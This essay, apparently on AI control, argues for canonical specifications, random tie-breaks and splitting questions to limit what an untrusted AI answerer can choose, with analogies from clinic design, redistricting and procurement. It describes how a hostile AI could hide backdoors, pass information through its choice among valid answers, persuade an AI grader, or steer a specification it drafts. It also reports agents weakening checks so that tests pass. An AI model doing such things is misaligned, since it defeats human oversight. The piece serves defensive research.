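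If the answerer is untrusted, the AI in the grading process is a more serious problem. Unlike an ordinary test, an AI that reads a patch may be persuaded by text inside it, and an AI that rewrites the tests to suit the patch can go wrong in even more ways. None of these benchmarks assumes that the answerer is hostile. FrontierCode comes closest by having each task's author play a lazy or malicious programmer and try to get a passing score with a bad patch, with help from Cognition's own coding agent, Devin. They look for incorrect or incomplete solutions that pass, not for complete, working solutions with a hidden second purpose.

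## Do extra constraints remove the choice or hand it to the specification writer?

The people who wrote the requirements for SWE-Bench Pro settled much of each design before any AI saw the task. This suggests an objection to getting canonical answers by adding constraints: the answerer has less to decide only because the specification writer has already made those decisions.

### Ten lines about a clinic

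If each added condition rules out half of the remaining valid answers, it takes log₂N conditions to get from N answers to one. An answerer who is free to pick any of the N makes all those yes-or-no distinctions by picking. If the answerer isn't allowed to make them, somebody has to write them into the specification.

Suppose a village wants a small clinic. The floor plan has ten features with two options each, and all 1,024 combinations fit the plot, the budget and the fire rules.

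| Line | Feature | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main entrance | Street side | Car park side |
| 2 | Reception desk | Left of the door | Right of the door |
| 3 | Toilets | Beside the waiting area | Far end of the corridor |
| 4 | Treatment rooms | East wing | West wing |
| 5 | Waiting area | One large room | Two small rooms |
| 6 | Staff room | Front | Back |
| 7 | Medicine store | Beside the nurses' office | Beside the back door |
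| 8 | Records room | North end | South end |
| 9 | Corridor doors | Sliding | Hinged |
| 10 | Cleaner's cupboard | Left of the corridor | Right of the corridor |

The writer adds ten lines to the specification, each requiring option A for a different decision. After the first line 512 plans remain, after the second 256, and after the tenth only AAAAAAAAAA remains.

Suppose the writer had reversed lines 3 and 7. The only plan left would be AABAAABAAA, which has the toilets at the far end of the corridor and the medicines by the back door, and is otherwise the same building. The checker would accept this plan and reject the first one. There are 1,024 ways to set the ten lines, and each leaves a different plan, so a writer who controls all ten can choose any plan, as the answerer could before. A writer who controls only lines 3 and 7 can choose among four plans.

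Real constraints are rarely this regular. A constraint that only an eighth of the plans meet narrows the choice as much as three halvings, and if the features depend on each other, reversing two lines could leave several plans or none. But whenever one plan out of 1,024 is left, the constraints together amount to ten halvings, however many lines they take.

The count doesn't show how much freedom the writer had in making those distinctions. The single sentence "Take option A wherever there is a choice" also leaves one plan. If people would accept only that rule or its opposite, the writer can choose between just two of the 1,024 plans, which is one yes-or-no choice instead of ten. A short conventional rule therefore gives the writer much less choice than ten separate constraints do, although whoever drew up the table of options may have arranged it to suit themselves.

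### Constraints that state a need

The transfer argument also treats all ten lines alike. Suppose patients and staff care about only three of them: toilets near the waiting area (line 3), medicines where a nurse can watch them (line 7) and doors that a wheelchair user can open (line 9). If a plan gets one point for each of these, a plan picked without regard to them scores 1.5 on average. Once the specification requires option A on those three lines, 128 plans remain and they all score 3. Specifying the other seven lines can't raise the score and only determines which of these equally good buildings the village gets.

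Three of the ten distinctions came from the people who will use the clinic, so an honest specification writer had no real choice about them. A reader can check any line by asking who would be worse off under option B. Nobody can answer that for the line about which side the reception desk goes on, so that line is only the writer's decision.

How much a constraint narrows the set is a poor guide to how much it matters. The line about the reception desk halves the set and benefits nobody. Suppose an engineer then discovers that the ventilation carries infections to the people waiting when the treatment rooms are in the west wing and there is one large waiting room. Ruling out the affected plans, a quarter of the 128, leaves 96 and uses up only log₂(128/96), or about 0.4, of a yes-or-no distinction, but the line that rules them out may be the most valuable in the document.

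Stating needs doesn't remove the answerer's discretion. With 96 plans left, a hostile answerer will look for one with a danger that no engineer has found. The village can leave the final choice to the answerer, give it to the specification writer, or draw lots among the 96. The transfer argument applies only if the writer makes the choice.

### Wishes and theorems

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how hard it is to state every need. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome its owner has described comes about. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The Pump can't process English, so the owner identifies her with a photo and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her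 body high into the air, which fits the description but doesn't save her.

The owner could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. He also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog dies fetching help. With each patch, he writes down one judgement he would have made at once if someone had shown him the result. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", which is finite but very long. In a note from May 2024 he adds that the story is about how complex human values are, and that he never meant it to show that an AI couldn't understand them.

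If he is right, a specification based only on needs could have more lines than anyone could write, none of them arbitrary. Even a complete specification could allow more than one answer, because there are many good ways to rescue someone from a fire, and an incomplete one could still narrow the choice to a single answer.

The result also depends on who or what picks from the remaining answers. Readers have objected that the Pump isn't malicious, since it only reruns events until one run qualifies. If the owner had asked only for his mother to be outside, alive and unhurt, most of the qualifying runs might have been ordinary rescues. His wish goes wrong partly because it rewards distance without limit. A good but incomplete list of constraints can be enough when the tie-break is neutral, but not when the answerer is hostile.

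A specification tight enough to be safe may also leave nothing worth asking. A fictional dialogue raises this worry when introducing the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of mathematics. Alice proposes safer ways to question an AI, and Bob finds flaws in them, until she arrives at an AI that may only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof, reports a single 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but says the AI is now useless, because most of the effort in his field, the theory of safe AI, goes into "thinking up the theorems". He guesses that if his colleagues had owned the system from the beginning, they would be a week or a month ahead.

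Alice suggests that the AI could also propose theorems. Bob replies that this would give the AI many ways to influence the design of future AI, restoring the discretion that Alice had removed.

Bob is describing a young field in which people hardly know what to ask, and he concedes that the box would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades. Design questions seem to fall between these two cases. The village knows that it wants toilets near the waiting area long before it knows how to fit them in, and on a harder site, any plan that met all its needs could be very useful. Bob's objection is stronger for the lines of the specification that go beyond those needs. To write them well, the writer needs a view on which of the remaining buildings is best, and by then the writer has done much of the architect's work.

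### Roman arches

The discussion under Fischer's post on using an untrusted optimiser shows what narrowing for its own sake might look like. A commenter imagined AI rewriting most of the world's software and asked how anyone could rule out a backdoor that needs one particular valid version of the code, a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing fault, all at once. Fischer replied that such versions should be very rare among the valid ones, which is the situation his proposal is meant for.

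The commenter gave an example in which one part of the program might have to declare each variable as late as possible and use only three registers (a processor's fastest storage slots), while another part had to declare everything at the start and use all the registers. Fischer asked whether the point was to force the code into some canonical form, so that a malicious author would have fewer degrees of freedom. The commenter had suggested changing the canonical form at random, and compared this to asking for a building's columns and then insisting that they all be Roman arches.

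None of these rules mentions backdoors. If they help, it is because a program with a backdoor probably breaks one of them by chance. This works best when the rules are chosen at random, since a person choosing them could pick ones that favor a particular program. Even then, a rule about where to declare variables allows a great many programs, and the answerer still chooses among them.

The drawbacks also vary from rule to rule. Moving a declaration usually has none. Restricting a program to three registers may slow it down, and requiring arches could change the whole building, because arches push sideways on whatever stands next to them.

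### What software engineers leave open

Software engineers generally regard unnecessary narrowing as a mistake. In 1985 the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer listed overspecification among the "seven sins of the specifier". *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) quotes his definition, under which a text overspecifies when part of it describes a possible solution and no feature of the problem. Another sin is silence, where the text omits a feature of the problem.

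Meyer's example was a small text-processing task that Peter Naur had published in 1969, together with a program and a proof that the program was correct. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of Meyer's paper, recounts that Goodenough and Gerhart later found seven errors in the program and wrote a far more careful specification. Meyer found that their version explained how to treat end-of-text characters, which only certain computers of the time used, but described what a line of text was only in passing, near the end. Their page of prose gave too much detail about the solution and too little about the problem. He warned that lengthening such texts to close the gaps only makes them worse, and recommended a short description for people, backed by a mathematical one for the details.

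The number of answers a specification allows doesn't measure its quality. For example, ten lines about reception desks and cupboards can leave only one possible clinic design without mentioning ventilation.

In 1989 the computer scientists Hayes and Jones argued that software specifications should not be executable, partly because running one may produce a single result where the writer meant to allow several. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, answered them example by example.

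Suppose, for example, that the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) have to be sorted by number. The record (1, a) has to come first, but the other two have the same number and can go in either order. Hayes and Jones wanted the specification to leave this order open, because some sorting methods keep equal records in their original order and others may not. Fuchs agreed. He wrote the specification in a logic language, which describes a relation between input and output instead of a procedure, and running it gave both orders.

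In another example, a file contains two identical lines, its new version contains only one, and the task is to list the edits that turn the old file into the new one. Deleting either line works, so Hayes and Jones expected more than one answer. Fuchs's runnable version of the specification gave those two answers, and he pointed out three more, which delete both lines and then put one back. Running a specification can show its writer how many answers are valid, which is useful to know before giving the specification to an untrusted answerer.

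Both sides wanted to leave the choice open because they trusted the programmer, who might know a faster method. An untrusted answerer could use the same freedom to pass information. Ten records with equal numbers can go in 3,628,800 orders, so the choice of order can convey nearly 22 yes-or-no distinctions, more than twice as many as in the clinic. The canonical rule "Keep equal records in their original order" leaves one answer, and someone who only wanted the records sorted by number loses nothing except perhaps a little speed.

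### Is the writer a safer person to choose?

Even where extra constraints hand the choice to the specification writer, that may be an improvement. A village council isn't trying to escape from a computer, as a hostile AI might be. The council can also publish its ten-line specification, and critics can ask the reason for each line. If a hostile AI proposes a plan instead, critics have to search the drawing for a danger without knowing what kind to look for.

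The council can also adopt its rules before it knows the question, as the county could with its ambulance stations. But if the same layout rules apply to every future clinic, some rules will fit some plots badly, and the council will have to accept that or let somebody grant exceptions.

The specification writer's ignorance also gives some protection, because a writer who can't recognise the one dangerous plan among 1,024 will rarely pick it, just as a neutral tie-break rarely would.

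But for the same reason, the writer can't recognise the best plan either. The writer's preferences are also less random than a lottery. A writer who has never heard of the ventilation problem might ask for treatment rooms in the west wing and one large waiting room because it looks tidy, and every clinic built to those rules would spread infections. A better-informed answerer could have warned the writer, but only if someone could have trusted the warning.

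The specification writer may also have personal interests. An official whose cousin makes sliding doors can correctly defend line 9 as helping wheelchair users. Publishing the specification reveals that line but not the official's motive, and ten lines with respectable reasons can still lead to the building the official wanted all along. People often make the same complaint about the rules for drawing electoral districts. Publication helps most with lines that have no reason behind them, such as the one about the reception desk. Critics can't show that this line is wrong, but they can ask the council to decide it by coin toss.

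### When an AI drafts the specification

All this assumes that a person writes the specification. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) mocks the promise that users will "just" state what they need and let AI write the code. He thinks writing requirements, particularly formal ones, is as hard as programming. Human programmers use common sense to repair slightly wrong requirements, but a correct code generator will implement them as written, "rightly or wrongly". His solution includes letting AI draft parts of the specification too, with people and proof tools checking them. He acknowledges that AI might then invent things in the specification as well as in the program.

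If an AI drafts all ten lines about the clinic, it has chosen the building, no matter who proposes the plan afterwards. How bad that is depends partly on the quality of such drafts, which researchers have begun to measure.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 164 short programming problems, asking for specifications in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. One problem is to sort every third element of a list and leave the rest alone. A good specification requires that the output contains the same elements as the input, that the other positions don't change, and that the elements at every third position are in order. Without the first requirement, a program could replace every third element with zero and pass.

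To catch specifications that are too permissive, Yang and colleagues tested each one on about 756 correct input–output pairs and ten incorrect ones. They made the incorrect pairs by introducing small errors into a working program. A specification passed if an AI could prove that it accepted every correct pair and couldn't prove that it accepted any incorrect one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on 1.22%.

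Those low scores reflect the difficulty of proving more than the quality of the specifications. When Yang and colleagues put specifications written by human experts through the first half of the test, the best AI prover could confirm only 30.49% of them. The best model's specifications may therefore have been nearly as good as the experts'. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) studies a smaller task, translating single sentences about how Java code should behave into formal language. With a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, 75% of the translations were correct on one set of sentences and 64% on another. The paper's tool, Monty, produces several candidates, has an AI translate each one back into English, and compares the result with the original clause by clause. It also runs the candidates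 against the code. These checks raised accuracy to 91.6% and 85%, but about one translation in twelve was still wrong on the first set and one in seven on the second.

The errors are easy to miss. According to one sentence, an element inserted at a valid position in a list will be at that position afterward. One candidate covered only positions before the old end of the list, so it missed insertion at the end. Two better candidates differed only in how they handled an empty value. For such cases, Liu and colleagues show the programmer a concrete example and ask whether the sentence should hold for it. This gives the choice back to a person in a form small enough to understand, although their experiments used a program with the right answers in place of the person.

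AI-written specifications can already be useful. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications for 48 open-source systems and then search for violations. They found 249 bugs and reproduced every one in the real code. But they warn that agents sometimes weaken the conditions a system has to meet to make the checks pass, and they consider human review expensive and unreliable. Their remedy is a pair of opposing checks. The model of the system has to allow everything the real program does in recorded runs, and the conditions have to exclude invalid states.

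One of their cases shows that a technical condition can hide a design choice. Database systems keep copies of their data on several servers, and a textbook condition is that the system may report an entry as committed only once most servers have it in durable storage. MongoDB can be set to report it earlier, when most servers have it in memory, because this is faster. The agents discovered this from the project's revision history and wrote a weaker condition to match. Neither condition is correct in general. The developers had decided how much safety to trade for speed, and the agents could find out what they had decided because the system already existed. For a clinic that nobody has built, an AI drafter would have to make such decisions itself.

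Drafts may also be too narrow. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared parts of a systems-engineering document written by general-purpose AI models with an expert's version. When the models were carefully prompted, language-processing software couldn't tell their text from the expert's, but a close reading found requirements that came too early, numbers with no basis, and a "propensity to overspecify". The models are old by now, but the finding is still a concern because a hostile drafter would steer the choice the same way, adding harmless-looking requirements until only the plan it wanted was left. A reader used to overly detailed AI drafts might not suspect them.

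People usually check whether a specification is too narrow by trying it on answers already known to be good, as Yang and colleagues did with their correct pairs. This test doesn't work when the specification is supposed to leave a single answer. Such a specification rejects almost every good clinic by design, so the rejection of a good clinic is not evidence of tampering.

The British government's research agency ARIA is paying for work on who should check AI-written specifications. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to produce systems along with proofs that those systems meet their specifications. As proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to audit those carefully. The programme is funding tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples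 and hidden assumptions. Ammann also treats specifications as choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and wants the people affected to have a say in them, possibly using bargaining rules. These are still aims, and the plan leaves open how much of the work AI can do, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI turns out to be.

The specification would be easier to audit if it separated the clinic's needs from the tie-break between plans that meet them. An AI could draft the requirements for toilets, medicines and doors. People could then remove any requirement if nobody can say who benefits from it, and test the rest on clinics they know to be good, since a good clinic should pass before the tie-break is applied. A random draw could then pick one of the remaining plans, so neither the drafter nor the answerer could influence that choice.

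## What has happened when human designers were bound by fixed rules?

Reformers have proposed impersonal rules for drawing electoral districts, and governments have imposed strict rules on officials who buy roads and bridges. As with fixed rules for AI, these rules leave people less room to act in bad faith, but may also give the public a worse result.

### Vickrey's mechanical mapmaker

Most US states redraw their congressional districts after each ten-year census. Whoever draws the lines can favour a party, which is called gerrymandering. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey argued that if no criterion could establish whether a map was fair in substance, reformers would have to settle for a fair procedure. Becker and Solomon (2020), in *Redistricting Algorithms*, quote his two conditions for such a procedure. It should be completely mechanical, with "no room at all for human choice" once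 it is set up, and the people who select it shouldn't be able to predict its outcome in any detail.

Vickrey thought it would be fairly easy to devise rules that produced district maps not much worse than those of a truly disinterested commission. Edward Forrest, another early enthusiast, wrote in 1964 that a computer's map had to be unbiased because two plus two always equals four. Becker and Solomon point out that a computer has no built-in way to tell a good map from a bad one, so a person has to define "good" first.

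The basic legal requirements allow an enormous number of district maps. Iowa builds its four congressional districts out of 99 whole counties, which by one estimate can be done in about 10^24 ways. Picking one map takes about 80 yes-or-no distinctions, compared with ten for the clinic.

Picking at random from all these maps would be neutral but useless. In a full-sized problem, according to Becker and Solomon, more than 99.999% of the maps with connected districts of equal population have such wild shapes that nobody would consider them. A lottery is useful only after someone adds a condition about shape.

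Compactness doesn't always single out one map either. A common measure of it counts the pairs of neighbouring areas that a map puts in different districts, and a lower count is better. A three-by-three grid of equal areas has 12 neighbouring pairs and can be divided into three connected districts of three areas in ten ways. Each district keeps exactly two pairs together, so all ten maps separate six pairs and tie.

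### The shortest line

In the early 2000s Warren Smith invented a procedure that comes close to Vickrey's mechanical ideal. It works as follows, according to Smith (2018), in *The shortest splitline algorithm*:

1. If the area needs only one district, stop.
2. Otherwise, divide the number of districts in two as evenly as possible. Seven becomes three and four.
3. Of all the straight lines that split the population in that ratio, draw the shortest.
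4. If several lines tie, take the one closest to north–south, and if some still tie, the westernmost.
5. Repeat the process on each side of the line.

Suppose a state is a rectangle 60 km from west to east and 40 km from north to south, with 900,000 people spread evenly across it, and needs three districts. Three divides into one and two, so the first line must leave a third of the people on one side. The two shortest lines that do this run north–south and are 40 km long, one 20 km from the western border and the other 20 km from the eastern border. The procedure's tie-break rule selects the western one. This leaves a 40 km square, which either a north–south or an east–west line could halve. The rule selects the north–south line, so the state gets three vertical strips of 300,000 people each.

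Now suppose a linguistic minority lives only in the southern third of the state and makes up the entire population there. Each vertical strip includes a third of their territory, so they are outnumbered two to one in every district. Horizontal strips would have given them their own district, but the lines would have been 60 km long.

If the state is turned on its side, so that it is 40 km wide and 60 km tall, the first line runs east–west, 20 km from either the southern or the northern border. The two possible lines have the same direction and neither is further west, so on a flat map the tie-break doesn't settle which one to use. The southern line gives the minority its own district. If the northern line is used, the next step divides the remaining southern square with a north–south line, and the minority has exactly half the voters in two districts. A rule meant to leave no choice has to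 cover such ties, even though real populations would almost never produce an exact one.

The procedure's great advantage is that anyone can check a map by running the program again. A 2011 petition to the White House, *Get rid of gerrymandering*, claimed that a single PC could district the whole country in a day, using 11 cents of electricity. The state doesn't need a human designer, so it avoids the risk of a dishonest one but also loses any help an honest one could have given.

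Rules that require the best map by some score are much harder to check. Becker and Solomon looked for the Iowa map that separates the fewest pairs of neighbouring counties while keeping district populations within 5% of equal. The minimum is 29 pairs. They tried three standard search methods twice each, and none of the short runs found it, though a slower, exact method did. When they allowed differences of 10% to 20%, they could establish only that the minimum was 27, 28 or 29.

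In *Theoretical Issues in Political Districting* (2011), Smith and a co-author distinguish procedures like splitline from contests. If a contest adopts the best-scoring map submitted, the winner may be the party with the best search program. That party may also find several maps tied for the top score and submit the one it prefers.

### Tidy districts and lopsided results

Straight lines don't prevent gerrymandering if someone can choose which straight lines to draw. In *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, Alexeev and Mixon (2017) divided Wisconsin into eight districts by repeatedly splitting it with lines, as Smith does, but chose the lines to help one party. They used votes from the 2016 presidential election, in which Trump beat Clinton in the state by 1,405,284 to 1,382,536. One set of lines gave Republicans a majority in all eight districts, and another gave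 Democrats a majority in seven.

They also analysed an idealised circular state with two districts, where each voter picks a party by coin toss. About half the time, the mapmaker's party has an overall majority, and the mapmaker can always draw a line that wins it both districts. When the party has a minority, the mapmaker can nearly always still win it one. In a large electorate, the mapmaker's party wins about 73% of the seats on average, with both districts as compact as possible.

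Requiring the shortest line removes this choice, but it doesn't make the results balanced, because the parties' voters live in different places. For example, a state that divides evenly between the parties might have five districts of 100 voters each. If one district is a city with 90 Democrats and the other four have 40 each, Democrats win half the votes but only one of the five seats, although nobody drew the lines to hurt them.

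Chen and Rodden (2013), in *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, found this pattern in many US states. They had a computer draw districts without party data, and the results still tended to favour Republicans because Democrats cluster in cities. Rodden and Weighill emphasise in later work that whether there is an advantage, and how large it is, depends on the state's political geography. Borodin and colleagues (2021) found that compactness requirements rule out only extreme gerrymanders and leave the more rural party with more power to gerrymander than its rival.

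These results come from compact maps in general, and splitline may do better or worse in a particular state. But the exact definition of compactness may not matter much. Saxon (2020), in *Reviving Legislative Avenues for Gerrymandering Reform with a Flexible, Automated Tool*, optimised maps under 18 definitions and compared how well they represented the parties and racial and ethnic minorities. The results were "markedly consistent", which suggests that a specification writer would struggle to win seats by switching from one measure to another. They don't show that compactness is neutral, since all 18 measures could favour the same groups.

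Splitline uses only the state's outline and where people live, so it doesn't account for whether a line runs through a town or a minority neighbourhood. Adding such concerns to the rule isn't easy. Becker and Solomon note that compliance with the Voting Rights Act, the federal law against racial discrimination in voting, is hard to express as a mathematical constraint. The campaign group Common Cause argues that nobody can tell whether representation is fair without hearing from the people represented. A procedure with no room for human choice can't use their testimony once it has started.

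How much is lost by following a blind rule depends on whether a compact map can also be good in other ways. Stephanopoulos (2026) compared large collections of computer-drawn maps, covering every electoral level in seven states and congressional districts in every state that has more than one. Trade-offs between compactness, partisan fairness and minority representation were generally weak or absent, so a mapmaker can usually improve a map in one of these respects without making it worse in another.

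This suggests that Vickrey's tradeoff sacrifices more than he expected. Most places have compact maps that also do well on fairness and the other criteria, but a mechanical rule does not search for them. A dishonest mapmaker, however, can find compact maps that do badly on those criteria, as the Wisconsin example shows.

### Eleven cents to see who wins

A common objection to automatic redistricting is that choosing the criteria is itself a political act. This is the transfer argument from the clinic example, applied to redistricting. The political scientists Micah Altman and Michael McDonald wrote in *The Dawn of Do-It-Yourself Redistricting* that people had greatly exaggerated both the promise and the peril of computers. Becker and Solomon point out that when a score combines several goals, such as keeping counties whole and equalising populations, a person has to set the weights, and small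 changes to those weights can have drastic consequences. In *The Rise of the Hal-mander*, Levin (2023) describes nearly automated redistricting in North Carolina in 2019 and in Mexico, and finds that the algorithms still required choices with political effects.

Vickrey's second condition dealt with this objection before anyone raised it with Smith. If the people choosing the rule can't predict whom it will favour, their political interests don't matter much.

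The condition was easier to meet in 1961 than it is now. Smith's page describes several alternatives to the original procedure. One follows the boundaries of census blocks, the small areas used in the census. Another allows only horizontal and vertical lines, and a third minimises how widely each district's residents are scattered. Smith wasn't confident enough to say which was best without seeing them applied to a large number of states. A party could now run that comparison in an afternoon, count the seats it would win under each version, and then offer a principled reason for choosing the one that gave it the most.

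Adopting the rule before the next census would help, because nobody would know exactly where people were going to live. But Democrats will probably still cluster in cities, so both parties could guess which of them a compactness rule would favour overall. A public draw, as in the ambulance example, can also keep people from predicting where a particular line will fall, but not from predicting the average result. Vickrey asked only that the outcome be unpredictable in detail, so a rule could meet his condition and still give one party a large, predictable advantage on average.

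Officials could also manipulate the result through the data. Smith warns that in the version that follows census blocks, a corrupt census office could draw blocks with smooth edges where it wanted the district lines and wiggly edges elsewhere. The shortest path would then follow the smooth edges. He considers the original procedure immune to this because it needs only the state's shape and each resident's location.

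American mapmakers seem to be moving towards software that pursues many goals rather than one simple rule. Amunson, Becker and colleagues (2026, *The Promise of Computational Redistricting*) expect that the maps drawn after the 2020 census were probably the last that politicians drew by hand, one district at a time. After 2030, algorithms may generate whole maps and evaluate them against several criteria. That could recover much of the quality that splitline gives up, but someone would again have to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

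### The cheapest bid

Redistricting research mostly compares real maps with maps a computer could have drawn. Public procurement, in which governments buy goods, services and building work, offers evidence from rules that officials have had to follow.

Suppose two builders bid to repair a town's bridge, one at €900,000 and the other at €950,000, and both meet the written requirements. Under a lowest-price rule, the cheaper bid wins, whoever runs the tender. An official with discretion might leave the cheaper builder off the list of invited bidders because its last two bridges needed expensive repairs. Another official might leave it off because a cousin owns the rival firm. A strict rule prevents both decisions, which look the same from outside.

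Many countries allow discretion only for contracts below a certain value. Economists can therefore use a regression discontinuity design, which compares contracts just below the threshold with those just above it. If the contracts are otherwise alike, any difference in the results comes from the rule.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) examines a large database of Italian public works. Above a set contract value, buyers had to hold an open auction. Below it, they could more easily use a restricted auction and had some say over which firms to invite. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, which could be a sign of favouritism. But the observed outcomes were no worse with discretion and may have been better, so buyers may have gone back to firms that did good work.

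Other work on Italy is less encouraging. VoxEU's *Public procurement* describes a study by Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues of a reform that gave officials more discretion in choosing firms. Politically connected firms then won a larger share of contracts, and the winning firms were less productive. The damage occurred mainly at lower-quality agencies.

In Hungary, discretion did more harm. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a reform that allowed a high-discretion procedure below a certain contract value. Unusually many contracts fell just under the threshold, which indicates that buyers adjusted values to avoid an auction. This makes a simple comparison of contracts on either side of the threshold unreliable, because buyers who avoid auctions may differ from those who don't. Szucs therefore combined evidence from the reform with a model of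 how buyers choose a procedure, and matched the contracts with data on the winning firms' accounts and political connections. Discretion raised prices, sent contracts to less productive firms and benefited politically connected ones.

The Czech Republic changed its thresholds in 2012 and 2016. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, examined construction contracts around both reforms and again found contracts bunched at the thresholds. An official who can't choose an auction's winner may still be able to avoid the auction by estimating the job's value slightly lower or splitting the job in two.

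### Where strict rules help

These studies disagree about discretion partly because they concern different officials. In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) measured how far procurement laws in 187 countries restrict the buyer's discretion. Stricter laws did not go with better outcomes overall, but they did in countries where the public sector had little capacity to get things done.

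Their explanation fits the bridge example. In a capable administration, officials mostly use discretion to keep out bad builders, and a strict rule stops them from doing so. In a weak one, officials use discretion badly or corruptly, so the rule does more good than harm. The country comparison is only a correlation, and countries with strict laws differ from others in many ways. But the Italian reform supports the same explanation within a single country, and Hoekman and Taş (2023), in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, also found that the effects of discretion depend on how effective the government is.

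A purchasing policy can have opposite effects under effective and ineffective officials. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied purchases of standard goods in Russia, where some tenders gave an advantage to domestic manufacturers. This advantage raised prices when effective officials ran the tender and lowered them when ineffective ones did.

Officials who are allowed to use judgment don't always do so. Ukrainian buyers may consider criteria besides price, within a limit of 30%. They did so in less than 0.26% of the purchases where the law allowed it, according to Transparency International Ukraine, which cites fear as one of the reasons. In the European Union, 57.5% of procurement procedures in 2025 used such criteria. In July of that year, a European Parliament committee called for buyers to seek the best ratio of quality to price instead of the lowest price. Officials who pick the cheapest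 bid seldom have to explain why, so they can keep following a fixed rule out of habit after the law stops requiring it.

### When the official is cleverer than the law

The procurement studies support the general idea behind the break-even formula, that restrictions are worth more the less we can trust the agent. But we can't use them to estimate the formula's values for an AI answerer, because a hostile superhuman one could do far more harm than a bad contract.

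A more awkward difference is that an untrusted AI could be extremely skilled, whereas weak administrations tend to be short of both skill and honesty. A strict rule therefore gives up little good judgment in a weak administration, but it might prevent an AI from producing a design much better than any person could. With the same freedom, the AI could also do more harm. The data from 187 countries don't show how to weigh the lost design against the potential harm, because no country has officials who are far more capable than everyone else and possibly hostile to all of them.

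People also obey rules for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Officials face auditors, courts and newspapers, and a firm that keeps winning contracts shows up in the records after a few years. That evidence is useful when each abuse is small and many more contracts will follow, but it doesn't help if the first bad answer is catastrophic.

The bunching below the thresholds probably does carry over to AI. Those officials noticed that they controlled a number on which the law depended, and a more capable agent would probably notice less obvious ones. A canonical rule for an AI therefore needs inputs that the AI can't influence, including the estimate that decides whether the rule applies. Splitline comes close to meeting this requirement if no one manipulates the census.

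The lowest-price rule would be a poor model even with honest inputs. It constrains the official choosing a bid, but the bidders still design the bridge, and the rule rewards them for leaving out precautions, just as a preference for the shortest plan would. A superhuman bidder could find far more ways to save money like this than a human builder can.

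## Which parts of an open-ended question can still have a canonical answer?

An asker can split the question instead of letting a rule settle all of it, as a mechanical map does with boundaries and a lowest-price rule does with builders. People then make the open choices, and the oracle answers only what the facts and the specification already determine. For example, "Where should the two ambulance stations go?" has three valid answers, but many related questions have only one.

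### Five questions about the ring road

| Kind of question | On the ring road | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does any design meet the specification? | Can two stations put every town within ten minutes? | Yes |
| What is the best achievable value? | With two stations, how small can the total of all six towns' drives to their nearest station be? | 40 minutes |
| What are all the valid designs? | Which pairs of towns work? | {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} |
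| Does our own design pass this test? | With stations in towns 2 and 5, is every town still within 20 minutes if any one stretch of road closes? | Yes |
| Which of our proposals scores best? | Which of {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,6} has the smallest total drive? | {1,3} and {2,6}, tied |

The answerer can show that some design works by giving the checker one that does. The checker should then discard it and report only "yes", because passing the design on would let the answerer choose which of the three placements the county sees. A "no" requires a proof that every design fails. This is easy to prove for a single station, which reaches only three of the six towns, but the proof may be very long on a real map. Either way, the county still has no plan, but it can add a condition, such as requiring a station in town 3, and ask again.

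Showing that 40 minutes is the best value takes both kinds of evidence, a placement that achieves it and a proof that no placement does better. The proof is that four towns have no station and each is at least ten minutes from one, so their travel times add up to at least 40 minutes. The value is unique even though three placements achieve it. If the county asks the same question for every number of stations from one to six, the answers are 90, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 minutes. A second station therefore saves 50 minutes and each further one saves 10, which might be enough for the council to settle on two before anyone has suggested a site. The council would then have to find a placement itself, but it could stop looking once it found one that achieves 40 minutes.

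A complete list is canonical only if the specification also fixes its order, since three placements can be listed in six orders. The checker also needs proof that the list is complete, which here means proof that the other twelve pairs fail. Otherwise the answerer could leave out {3,6} and so make part of the county's choice for it.

When there are several goals, the whole Pareto front takes the place of a single best value. If the county wants few stations and short drives, the front has six points, from one station and 90 minutes of driving to six stations and no driving. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) produced the first machine-checkable proofs that such a list of points is complete, for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Each time their program finds a design, it adds a condition excluding that design and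 every other that is no better on any goal. The list is complete when no design can meet all the conditions. The program logs its steps, and a separate checker verifies them. On test problems with two to five goals, logging made the program 14% to 29% slower on average. Checking the log then took roughly 19 to 48 times as long as solving the problem.

Several designs can share one point on the front, and these proofs cover only one design per point. On the ring, 45 designs share the six points, and an answerer who may pick one design for each point can do so in 22,680 ways. That choice amounts to about 14 yes-or-no distinctions, more than the clinic's whole floor plan. An asker who doesn't trust the answerer should therefore take only the numbers, not the designs. Jabs and colleagues leave proofs that cover every design to future work.

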